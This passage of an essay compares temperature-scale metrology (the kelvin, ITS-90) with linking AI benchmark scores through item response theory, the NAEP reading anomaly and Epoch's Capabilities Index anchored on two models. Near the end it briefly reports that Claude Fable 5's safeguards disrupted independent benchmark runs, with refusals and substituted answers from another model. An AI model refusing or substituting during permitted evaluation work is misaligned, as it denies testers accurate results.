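The idea for this change goes back to Max Planck in 1900, but physicists did not act on it immediately. *The redefinition of the kelvin* (Gaiser, 2026) lists the conditions that the international thermometry committee set in 2014. The uncertainty in k had to fall below one part in a million, and at least two fundamentally different methods had to contribute, each with a result good to three parts in a million. The second condition guards against an error like sorption, which can affect every instrument of one kind. By 2017 laboratories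 had suitable results from the speed of sound in a gas, the effect of a gas on an electrical capacitor, and the random voltage that heat produces in a resistor.

When k became exact, its remaining uncertainty of 0.37 parts per million passed to the triple point of water, which now has a measured value of 273.1600 K with an uncertainty of 0.0001 K. But triple-point cells agree with one another to better than 0.00005 K, so laboratories still use them for the most precise work near that temperature.

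### The International Temperature Scale of 1990

Few laboratories can measure thermodynamic temperature directly. In 1899 the physicist Hugh Callendar remarked that only someone who had worked with a gas thermometer could realise "the extent of its shortcomings" (quoted in Machin 2026, *The emergence of temperature scales*). Since 1927 there has therefore been a second, practical scale for calibrating more convenient instruments so that their readings come close to thermodynamic temperature. The current version is the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90).

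The International Temperature Scale of 1990 has 17 fixed points, from the vapour pressure of liquid helium to the freezing point of copper, each with an assigned temperature. The boiling point of water is not one of them. The scale also specifies which instrument to use between the points. From 13.8 K to the freezing point of silver, at 961.78 °C, that instrument is a platinum resistance thermometer.

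To calibrate a platinum resistance thermometer between 0 and 30 °C, a technician needs only the triple point of water and the melting point of gallium, at 29.7646 °C. Suppose the platinum wire has a resistance of 25 ohms at the triple point. Under the scale, an ideal wire would have 1.11813889 times that resistance at the gallium point, or 27.9535 ohms. A real wire's resistance differs slightly, and a prescribed formula uses the difference to correct every reading in the range.

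The numbers for the fixed points came from the best measurements available in the 1980s, which did not always agree. According to the BIPM, two series of gas-thermometer measurements differed by about 0.03 K at 730 K, and the people who drew up the scale had to compromise between them. Some of the numbers are now known to be slightly wrong, but they still count as exact on the scale. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019) states that they stay unchanged while the scale is in force, even if research reveals a bias.

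Anyone who needs the thermodynamic temperature can look up the difference. BIPM's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90* includes these values:

| | Value on ITS-90 | Thermodynamic temperature minus ITS-90 | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple point of argon | −189.3442 °C | −0.0042 K | 0.00015 K |
| Boiling water | 99.974 °C | +0.0097 K | 0.0006 K |
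| Freezing zinc | 419.527 °C | +0.014 K | 0.007 K |
| Freezing silver | 961.78 °C | +0.046 K | 0.014 K |
| Freezing copper | 1,084.62 °C | +0.052 K | 0.020 K |

The correction for boiling water gives 99.974 + 0.010 = 99.984 °C, the best estimate mentioned earlier. At the copper point the difference is five times as large, and its uncertainty is more than a third of its size.

### Four practices for replacing an anchor

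Metrologists have changed the anchors of the temperature scale several times without making old readings useless. They did this with four practices that people who maintain reference tasks for AI models could also try.

**An anchor can be replaced without noticeably moving the numbers.** When the practical scale switched from the ice point to the triple point in 1960, the triple point was set at 0.01 °C, which kept melting ice within 0.0001 degrees of zero. The same revision recommended freezing zinc in place of boiling sulphur, because zinc was more reproducible. The zinc point was set at 419.505 °C so that a thermometer calibrated with zinc would agree with one calibrated with sulphur. In 2019 the Boltzmann constant was likewise fixed at a value that kept the best estimate for the triple point at 273.16 K. In each case somebody had to measure the new anchor on the old scale before the old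 anchor was dropped.

Some changes to the practical scale have been larger. *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90* (Fellmuth, 2018) reports that many users could see the changes of 1968. The value assigned to the freezing point of gold, for example, rose from 1,063 to 1,064.43 °C, then fell to 1,064.18 °C in 1990. These changes were meant to bring the scale closer to thermodynamic temperature.

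**A scale's definition should be separate from its practical realisation.** The definition of the kelvin does not prescribe an experiment. A separate guide lists acceptable methods, and the BIPM can update it without changing the unit, as it did in 2024. ITS-90 has its own fixed values, so the 2019 redefinition of the kelvin did not change any temperatures on it, and no laboratory had to recalibrate a thermometer. Brickwedde promised the same about the practical scale then in use before the 1954 vote.

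**Values should stay fixed within a version.** Stimson knew in 1961 that the practical scale differed from the thermodynamic one. He preferred to leave the practical scale's values alone while the differences were uncertain, to avoid "the confusion which would result from too frequent changes". This leaves a known bias, which most users never notice, but it means that two laboratories that calibrate with zinc twenty years apart assign it the same number.

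A frozen version needs a rule for when to replace it. BIPM's *Highlights of the WG-CTh since 2024* sets out the conditions a thermometry working group proposes for replacing ITS-90. The group wants better measurements above 400 K from at least two fundamentally different methods, and a study of whether the benefits would justify the cost. It also wants a tested substitute for the triple point of mercury, one of the scale's current fixed points. Carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride are the main candidates.

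**Publishing conversions.** Fellmuth's guide contains formulas for converting between successive practical scales and estimates of how far they differ from thermodynamic temperature. In *The impact of changing temperature scales on the climate record*, Merlone, Pavlasek and colleagues (2026) describe a program that converts readings between −50 and 50 °C from the earlier scales to ITS-90. They applied it to the daily temperatures recorded at Brera in Milan from 1927 to 2010. They needed the conversion to be sure that its effect was negligible compared with the uncertainty of the thermometers and of the other corrections climatologists make to such records.

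Converting an old reading requires knowing which scale it was taken on, and conversion cannot make the reading more precise. Between 630 and 1,064 °C, the 1968 scale relied on a thermocouple, a pair of joined wires of different metals, and was reproducible only to 0.1 or 0.2 degrees. A reading of 900 °C from 1975 can be converted to the 1990 scale, but it remains uncertain by about that much.

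## Linking test scores through shared tasks

Before metrologists dropped boiling sulphur from the practical temperature scale, they compared it with freezing zinc. Similarly, when makers of school tests replace old questions, they keep some of the old ones in the new test. This is a form of linking, which puts results from two tests on one scale through the tasks or test-takers they share. The method starts from a formula that connects ability, difficulty and success.

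### The logistic curve

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates ability and difficulty together. One of its standard formulas is

expected success = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

Here C is an AI model's capability, D is the difficulty of a task or benchmark on the same scale, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly expected success rises with capability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for single questions, where expected success is the probability of a right answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses it for whole benchmarks, where expected success is the expected score.

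With a slope of 1, a model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the difficulty. Expected success is 73 percent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 95 percent when it is three units above, and 27 percent when it is one unit below. With a slope of 2, the change is sharper: expected success is 88 percent one unit above the difficulty and 12 percent one unit below. A whole benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, and a gentle one if it mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

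The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which equal exp(a(C − D)). Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a version with the same slope for every task to place 35 AI models on one scale, based on their results on 16 benchmarks. An increase of 200 points on this scale triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3 to the power 2.3, or about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a chance of about 93 percent.

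The plain formula gives expected success rates from 0 to 100 percent, which doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four answers gets about 25 percent right. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a version with a third number for each question, which raises the minimum expected success rate. With a minimum of 25 percent, expected success at C = D is 62.5 percent instead of 50.

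### Two things the results cannot settle

Expected success depends only on the product a(C − D), and many sets of numbers give the same product:

| | C | D | a | a(C − D) | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| After adding 10 to C and D | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| After multiplying C and D by 10 and dividing a by 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 73% |

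As with Elo ratings, adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Stretching the scale also changes no prediction if every slope shrinks by the same factor, because the smaller slopes cancel the larger differences. Testing therefore can't show which of these scales is right, so testers have to choose a zero and a unit, just as the maker of an unmarked thermometer has to place two marks.

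Tasks can set both the zero and the unit of a capability scale. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and estimate everything else relative to it. Fixing the difficulties of two tasks would also work. Test-takers can set the zero and unit instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index assigns values to two AI models, and Krumdick and colleagues assume that models' abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

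Setting the zero point separately for two tests can hide progress between them. If testers calibrate one test on the models of 2023 and another on the models of 2026, and put zero at the average model each time, the average capability is 0 in both years, however much the models have improved.

### Calculating the link

If two scales differ only in zero and unit, a task's difficulty D on one is related to its difficulty on the other by a straight line, D_old = k × D_new + m. The mean-and-spread method finds k and m from the shared tasks. The stretch k is the standard deviation of their difficulties on the old scale divided by the standard deviation on the new one. The shift m is their average difficulty on the old scale minus k times their average on the new one.

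Suppose three shared tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale. Testers then calibrate a new test on new models alone, setting zero at the average new model's capability, and the same tasks come out at −3, −2 and −1. The tasks look easier only because the new models are better, which puts the zero higher. The difficulties have the same spread on both scales, so k = 1, and their averages are 0 and −2, so m = 2. Testers must therefore add 2 to every capability and difficulty on the new scale to convert it to the old one.

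After this correction, the average new model has a capability of 2, which shows the progress that the separate scales hid. A new task with a difficulty of 1.5 moves to 3.5, which places it on the old scale even though no old model has attempted it. The correction does not change the predictions. The average new model is still 2 units above the middle shared task and still has an 88 percent chance of solving it.

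If the new difficulties had been −2, −1.5 and −1, their spread would be half as large as on the old scale. Then k = 2 and m = 0 − 2 × (−1.5) = 3. A score of 0.5 on the new scale would become 4 on the old one, and testers would also have to halve the slopes.

Shared models can link two scales in the same way as shared tasks. If the same three models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale and −2, −1 and 0 on the new one, the shift is again 2. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* describes this method for large collections of questions. It divides the collection into subsets, calibrates each separately and joins them through the models that answered every subset. Language models can answer every question in a large collection, which human students can rarely do.

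The accuracy of the shift depends on the accuracy of the shared tasks' estimated difficulties. If the old-to-new difference for each shared task has an independent error of 0.6, the average of three has an error of 0.6/√3, or about 0.35, and the average of 36 has an error of 0.1. An error in the stretch, k, has a larger effect farther from the shared tasks, just as a misplaced boiling mark causes larger errors farther from the freezing mark. If k should be 1.0 but is estimated as 1.1, a model 5 units above the average shared task is placed 0.5 too high.

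### Chains of benchmarks

Linking test scores requires shared tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the models involved. According to Krumdick and colleagues, the information a question gives about a model's capability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 99 percent, so testers would need about 25 times as many questions with a 99 percent success rate to place the model on the scale with the same precision.

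As benchmarks saturate, testers have to connect them in a chain. Suppose three benchmarks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0, 4 and 8. A model with a capability of 2 scores 88 percent on the easiest, 12 percent on the middle one and close to zero on the hardest. A later model with a capability of 6 scores nearly 100 percent on the easiest, 88 percent on the middle one and 12 percent on the hardest. Testers can use the earlier model's scores to estimate the distance between the first two benchmarks, and the later model's scores to estimate the distance between the last two. Adding these distances gives 8, the distance between the easiest and the hardest.

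Ho and colleagues connected 38 benchmarks and 179 models in this way, estimating all the links at once instead of one after another. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale is weakest at the top. Most scores on the newest benchmarks are still close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult those benchmarks are.

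When link errors are independent, their squares add. Four links with an error of 1 unit each give a total error of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 units, and sixteen links give 4. The total grows more slowly than the number of links because some links are too long and others too short, so their errors partly cancel. Errors with a common cause don't cancel. If every link is 1 unit too long, perhaps because testers always calibrate new benchmarks while most scores are still near zero, four links are 4 units too long. Errors in the stretch multiply, so if four links each stretch the scale 5 percent too much, together they stretch it about 22 percent too much.

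*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how precisely existing data can establish a single link. One case was METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Seven models had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of the test. For each doubling on the old version, results on the new one rose by 1.206 doublings, a factor of about 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390 doublings. The new version therefore seems to stretch the scale as well as shift it. But with seven models, a test for stretching can reliably detect a departure from a one-to-one relationship only if it is at least about 25 percent. METR would need about 31 shared models to detect a departure of 10 percent.

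Costa's other case shows that the answer can depend on the choice of curve. Six models had scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of new scores against old ones was 0.976 in log odds, which rise linearly with capability under the logistic formula, and 1.312 in raw percentages. A pure shift would have a slope of 1. Costa recommends that anyone revising a benchmark plan the link in advance, with shared models or tasks chosen from across the old score range.

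### Choosing and screening anchor questions

Educational testers have linked test scores for decades. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of students since 1969. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, recounts that NAEP published roughly half of its questions after an early assessment and kept the rest secret for the next one. Because NAEP never reused a published question, fewer and fewer old questions remained, which was one reason the assessment was redesigned in the early 1980s.

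A question can become easier or harder even if it is kept secret, so testers compare the shared questions with one another. Suppose three of them imply shifts of 2, 2 and 3.5. The average is 2.5, but the last question has probably changed relative to the others, and without it the shift is 2. Testers call such a change differential item functioning. They can keep the question in the test but estimate its difficulty again, as if it were new. NAEP did this in 1994 with three of the 195 reading questions in its long-term series.

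This screening detects only questions whose difficulty has changed relative to the rest. If all the anchor tasks leaked and became easier for AI models by the same amount, none would stand out, and testers would mistake the leak for progress.

The questions kept for linking also determine what the linked scale measures. When analysts connected NAEP's assessments from the 1970s to the new design, they could use only some of the old questions. Haertel warns that the resulting scales may not fully represent the objectives behind the original tests.

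### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP's best-known failure came from a change in the conditions under which its questions were asked. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) took over the assessment in 1983. It grouped the questions into blocks and put two or three blocks in each booklet. Each block appeared at the beginning, middle and end of different booklets, and every pair of blocks appeared together in at least one booklet. Students in the same room received different booklets in rotation, so each question went to a random cross-section of students.

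ETS tested reading with this design in 1984 and again in 1986. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 9- and 17-year-olds did substantially worse in 1986, while 13-year-olds did slightly better. The apparent loss for the 17-year-olds equalled about two years of normal growth.

*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's executive director as saying that if the drop in reading scores were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Other reading tests showed no such drop, and NAEP's results in other subjects looked normal. Investigators checked the sampling, statistics and question types, and even considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion on the day of the test had upset the students. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control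 but could not identify the cause.

A 15-member panel appointed by the Education Department found that the 1986 test was given 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and included more background questions. It suggested that these changes mainly affected weaker readers, since the gap between low and high scores had widened. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) also reports that the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall disagreed. She held that the fall in scores was real and that a shift away from phonics might have harmed weaker 9-year-olds. Haertel, who chaired the panel, answered that curricula do not change that fast.

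In 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to a sample of students. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the researchers concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and was back at its earlier level by 1988. The steep drop in the 1986 scores probably arose because the 1986 test put the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) names question order as one of the changes that contributed. But the researchers still did not fully understand the 1986 results, which NAEP left out of its trend reports.

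A small rise in a question's difficulty can make ability appear to fall. Suppose students have an ability of 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0, so 73 percent answer it correctly. In a new booklet the question comes later, which leaves students less time for it and raises its difficulty to 0.4. Now 65 percent of students with the same ability answer it correctly. An analyst who still assigns the question a difficulty of 0 will conclude that ability has dropped to 0.6. Comparing the questions with one another won't expose the mistake if the new booklet makes all of them harder by the same amount.

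Testers can measure the effect of changing the booklets by giving both versions in the same year, which NAEP calls a bridge study. Suppose they divide the students at random, and one half scores 73 percent with the old booklets while the other scores 65 percent with the new ones. Apart from sampling error, the difference must come from the booklets, so the testers can add 0.4 logits to abilities measured with the new ones. AI testers can give both versions to the same model, because a frozen model tested in separate sessions keeps no memory of the first version when it takes the second.

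Zwick, Beaton and colleagues summed up their advice as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." *Context Effects*, a page of NAEP's technical documentation, gives specific rules for doing this. Questions that measure change should appear in identical test forms, with identical timing and conditions. NAEP always keeps the questions of a block together and replaces only a few blocks after each round. It treats an estimated difficulty as valid only in the context where students answered the question. Where it can, it links two tests through equivalent random samples of students instead of through shared questions. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues also recommended that NAEP use a new question for long-term trends only after it has appeared in two consecutive assessments.

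A test's content becomes dated if it is never changed. The objectives for NAEP's first mathematics assessment included "slide rule computation" for 17-year-olds. NAEP therefore maintains two series, a main assessment that follows changes in teaching and a long-term one that changes as little as possible. It stopped the long-term series in science after 1999 because many of the questions were seriously out of date. When it modernised the reading and mathematics series in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side, and the results differed by only a few points. *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens* (Mahnken, 2026) reports that the average score for 9-year-olds in the long-term series had risen 4 points since 2022.

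### Language models and shared questions

Researchers now use a few shared questions to place new language models on an existing scale. Krumdick and colleagues had 65 models answer the same 109,564 questions. In each trial, they estimated the questions' difficulties and slopes from 55 of the models, then held these values fixed to place the other ten. Their method measures several abilities at once and chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. After only 16 questions, it predicted a new model's scores on 112 tasks it had not sampled, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

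CAISI used its scale in a similar way when it estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from a subset of the tasks. In a later evaluation with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI combined tasks from several benchmarks to estimate the cyber capability of another model, Kimi K3.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies screening for changed questions to language models by comparing versions of the same benchmarks in different languages. For each language, it chooses as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. It uses these anchors to align that language's difficulty scale with the English one, then looks for other questions that behave differently. This avoids assuming that models are equally able in that language and English.

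The curve does not have to be logistic. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) places benchmark scores on a shared ability scale by fitting a separate curve to each benchmark and requiring that expected scores never fall as ability rises.

All these methods estimate difficulty from few test-takers. NAEP tested about 100,000 students in a round in the 1980s, whereas Krumdick and colleagues' data contain almost 1,700 questions for every model. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard estimation tools were built for human testing. AI benchmarks typically have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' capabilities may form clusters. Costa cites simulations by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues as evidence that such samples can make the question estimates and the rankings unstable.

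## A capability index with two AI models as its fixed points

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the closest existing counterpart to Celsius's scale. Epoch assigns 130 to the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and scores every other model relative to those two. The index grew out of the "Rosetta Stone" method of Ho and colleagues, who had tied their scale to the WinoGrande benchmark.

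### Which results and models count

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports 264 scored models. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Because developers may publish only flattering results, Epoch relies on its own tests and the leaderboards, whose results are published whatever they show, to limit that bias.

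Epoch first adjusts the scores so that they run from 0 to 100 percent. On a four-option test, guessing earns 25 percent, so Epoch counts that as zero. A score of 70 percent then becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60 percent. Epoch also corrects for faulty tasks. The first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, had an error rate of 43 percent in its main tiers, so Epoch treats 57 percent as a full score.

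A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify for the index, because scores near either end reveal little about its capability. Once it qualifies, all its scores count. Epoch uses the model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the reasoning setting or provider, but does not merge versions released on different days. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 therefore counts separately from the anchor, and Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* gives its score as 133.

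### From a joint fit to two marks

Epoch AI assumes the logistic curve described earlier and estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which produces thousands of complete sets of values, called draws, that are all plausible given the scores, rather than a single best set. The fit does not use release dates or computing power. Each benchmark has its own amount of random scatter, which shrinks towards the ends of the score range. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50 percent, they scatter by 6 points when it is 90 percent.

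At this stage the capabilities are on a raw scale, with its zero at the average benchmark difficulty. Epoch then converts each draw separately:

index = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

This is the two-mark formula of a Celsius thermometer with different numbers at the marks. Three invented draws show what it does:

| | Raw capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Raw capability of GPT-5 | Raw capability of a newer model | Index of the newer model |
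|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 170.0 |
| Draw 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 173.3 |
| Draw 3 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 166.4 |

The raw capabilities of the two anchors differ from draw to draw, but the formula always returns 130 for one and 150 for the other. The anchors are certain only in the sense that these scores are fixed. The uncertainty in their raw capabilities passes to the other models' scores, just as the Boltzmann constant's uncertainty passed to the triple point of water in 2019. Epoch publishes the average over all draws and an interval containing the middle 90 percent of them.

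The scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 show this effect. GPT-5.1, which is closely related to the upper anchor, had an interval only 2.3 points wide, from 148.5 to 150.8. The interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, and the interval for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, ran from 85.6 to 103.4. Epoch calculated these intervals by a different method, refitting the index to 500 random resamples of the data, but this method also gave the anchors no interval.

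### Two benchmarks of equal difficulty

A position on the index corresponds to an expected score on each benchmark. Epoch's example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
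| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row is calculated from the odds, which rise by a factor of 16, from 1 to 4 at 20 percent to 4 to 1 at 80 percent. Dividing the natural logarithm of 16, which is 2.77, by each benchmark's slope gives 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 well, but not those near 170, where the expected score is above 99 percent. On WeirdML, the expected score at 170 is still about 88 percent. The curve gives only expected scores, and models' actual scores differ from them. GPT-5 scored 66 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, compared with an expected 72 percent.

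### What the common scale has shown

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The index sets this gap of 0.84 at 20 points, so one unit on their scale equals about 24 index points. GPT-4, at 1.60 on their scale, would score 125 on the index. Epoch's September 2026 table lists it at 126.2, although the data had grown a great deal by then.

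Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points. In their data, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. By itself this is weak evidence of an acceleration, because their method also detected one in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Epoch's later figures also suggest an acceleration, with 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

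The scale also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85 percent of the variation (R² = 0.85). By that line, the time horizon doubles every 0.19 units of capability, or 4.5 index points. Epoch gave a figure of about 5 points when it launched the index. Ho and colleagues also estimated, with much less certainty, that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The range across three families of models was from 1 to 50.

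Giving each model a single number is a simplification, and the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

### Readings far above GPT-5

GPT-5 ranked first among 136 models when OpenAI released it. By November 2026 it ranked 71st of 242, and the best score was 173. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had reported a top score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead. Epoch's trend, fitted to data from the start of September, had put the frontier at 168 by mid-November, with a prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.

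The leading model is now 23 points above the upper anchor, farther than the anchors are from each other, and that distance magnifies any error in the anchors. If Epoch's fit places GPT-5 too high by the equivalent of one point, the anchors seem to be 21 points apart instead of 20. Rescaling that gap to 20 shrinks every model's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the same ratio. For a model that should score 170, the lead falls from 40 points to 40 × 20/21 = 38.1, so the model scores 168.1. A model that should score 190 scores 187.1.

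An error in the lower anchor changes the score less. If the fit places Claude 3.5 Sonnet one point too low, the separation is again 21, but the model appears 41 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its score is 130 + 41 × 20/21, or 169.0. An error in GPT-5's position shifts a score of 170 by about twice the error, while an error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's position shifts it by about the size of the error.

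Epoch's intervals include random errors of this kind, because the distance between the anchors varies from draw to draw. They do not include errors common to all the draws, such as the error caused by an anchor whose benchmark results overstate its general ability. Within a single fit, the choice of anchors can't change the order of the models or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but it matters when comparing numbers from two different fits.

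### Old scores that move

Epoch refits everything as new results arrive, and it warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. Suppose the raw capabilities are 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3 for GPT-5 and 3.2 for a third model, which puts the third model at 152. GPT-5 then does unexpectedly well on a new benchmark, and its raw estimate rises to 3.1. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the third model drops to 151.

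Some actual shifts have been larger. Near the index's launch, Epoch AI fitted it to 39 benchmarks and 147 models. In the first column below, the values for GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from that fit, and the values for the other two models come from a somewhat later Epoch AI table. The November values come from Epoch AI's pages on individual models, including *Claude Opus 4.5*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5 nano*.

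| | Early fit | 1 September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 139.2 | 141.1 | 139 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | 148 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | 155 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | 153 |

GPT-5.2 started two points behind Gemini 3 Pro and ended two points ahead. The two models' early intervals overlapped widely, so the reversal does not contradict Epoch's earlier estimates, but a reader who had ranked the models by their central figures would have had to swap them. Claude Opus 4.5 also rose, from 150.0 in September to 152 in November.

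No conversion formula can undo these movements. A straight-line formula would recover the old numbers if only the zero and the unit had changed, but a straight line that keeps 130 and 150 fixed keeps every other number fixed too. The movements must therefore come from the data or the method, and both changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's early score is for one reasoning setting, whereas its later scores combine its best results. *Changelog* (2026), the version history of another ability index, NCRI, makes the same distinction. It allows conversion between versions that differ only in their labels, but says that numbers from before and after a September 2026 refit "may not share a table". The temperature scale of 1990 avoids the problem by keeping the values of all its fixed points until a new version replaces it. Epoch's index keeps only two values fixed, so anyone who quotes a score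 from it should give the date.

Epoch says it may revisit the calibration points as new models and benchmarks come in. By November 2026 it had kept both numbers but changed the reference state for one of them. At first, 150 was assigned to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and GPT-5 at high effort had its own score of 149.6. Now 150 is assigned to GPT-5's best results at any setting. This change raised the anchor's score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, from 87 to 91 percent.

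### Whether a model can be kept like ice

Anyone with a freezer can make ice to calibrate a thermometer, but outsiders can test Epoch's two anchor models only while the developers allow access. The developers have not released the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and companies eventually withdraw old versions. Once an anchor is withdrawn, its recorded results still count in the fit, so the scale remains usable, but nobody can run the anchor on a new benchmark. New benchmarks then connect to it only through other models, and each link adds error, a difficulty Lambert also had with La Hire's broken thermometer.

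Losing access to the older anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes little difference for the hardest benchmarks. It scored 1 percent on FrontierMath and 7 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, so its results already revealed little about them. Losing GPT-5 matters more because its abilities still fall within the range that many current tests measure.

Even while a model is available, another model may answer some of the questions put to it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5's safeguards interfered with independent tests. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own set of benchmarks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place on roughly 8 percent of the tasks. Testers could accept those answers, which made the score partly Opus 4.8's, or count Fable 5's refusals as failures.

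The harness can matter far more. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. With an adapter from OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9 percent. ARC-AGI-3 is not part of the index, but on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope the difference would be about 30 index points, one and a half times the distance between the anchors.

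Reasoning settings have a smaller but still noticeable effect. In Epoch's early data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. Taking the best result avoids having to choose a setting, but the best result tends to rise as testers try more settings and providers, partly by luck. If people kept retesting an anchor model, its estimated raw capability would slowly rise, which would lower the scores of the models above it.

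Open-weight models, which anyone can download and store, would solve the problem of access. Two of them scored close to the present anchors in September 2026: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 129.0, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 152.0, which Epoch AI lists as having unrestricted open weights. Epoch could fix those scores permanently, much as metrologists gave freezing zinc the value it had on the sulphur scale. But the scores are not known precisely enough to replace the anchors without risking a change in the scale. Llama's interval runs from 124.7 to 130.8, and GLM's from 150.2 to 154.0. If the models were really 26 points apart and Epoch fixed the distance at 23, all later differences would be about 12 percent too small.

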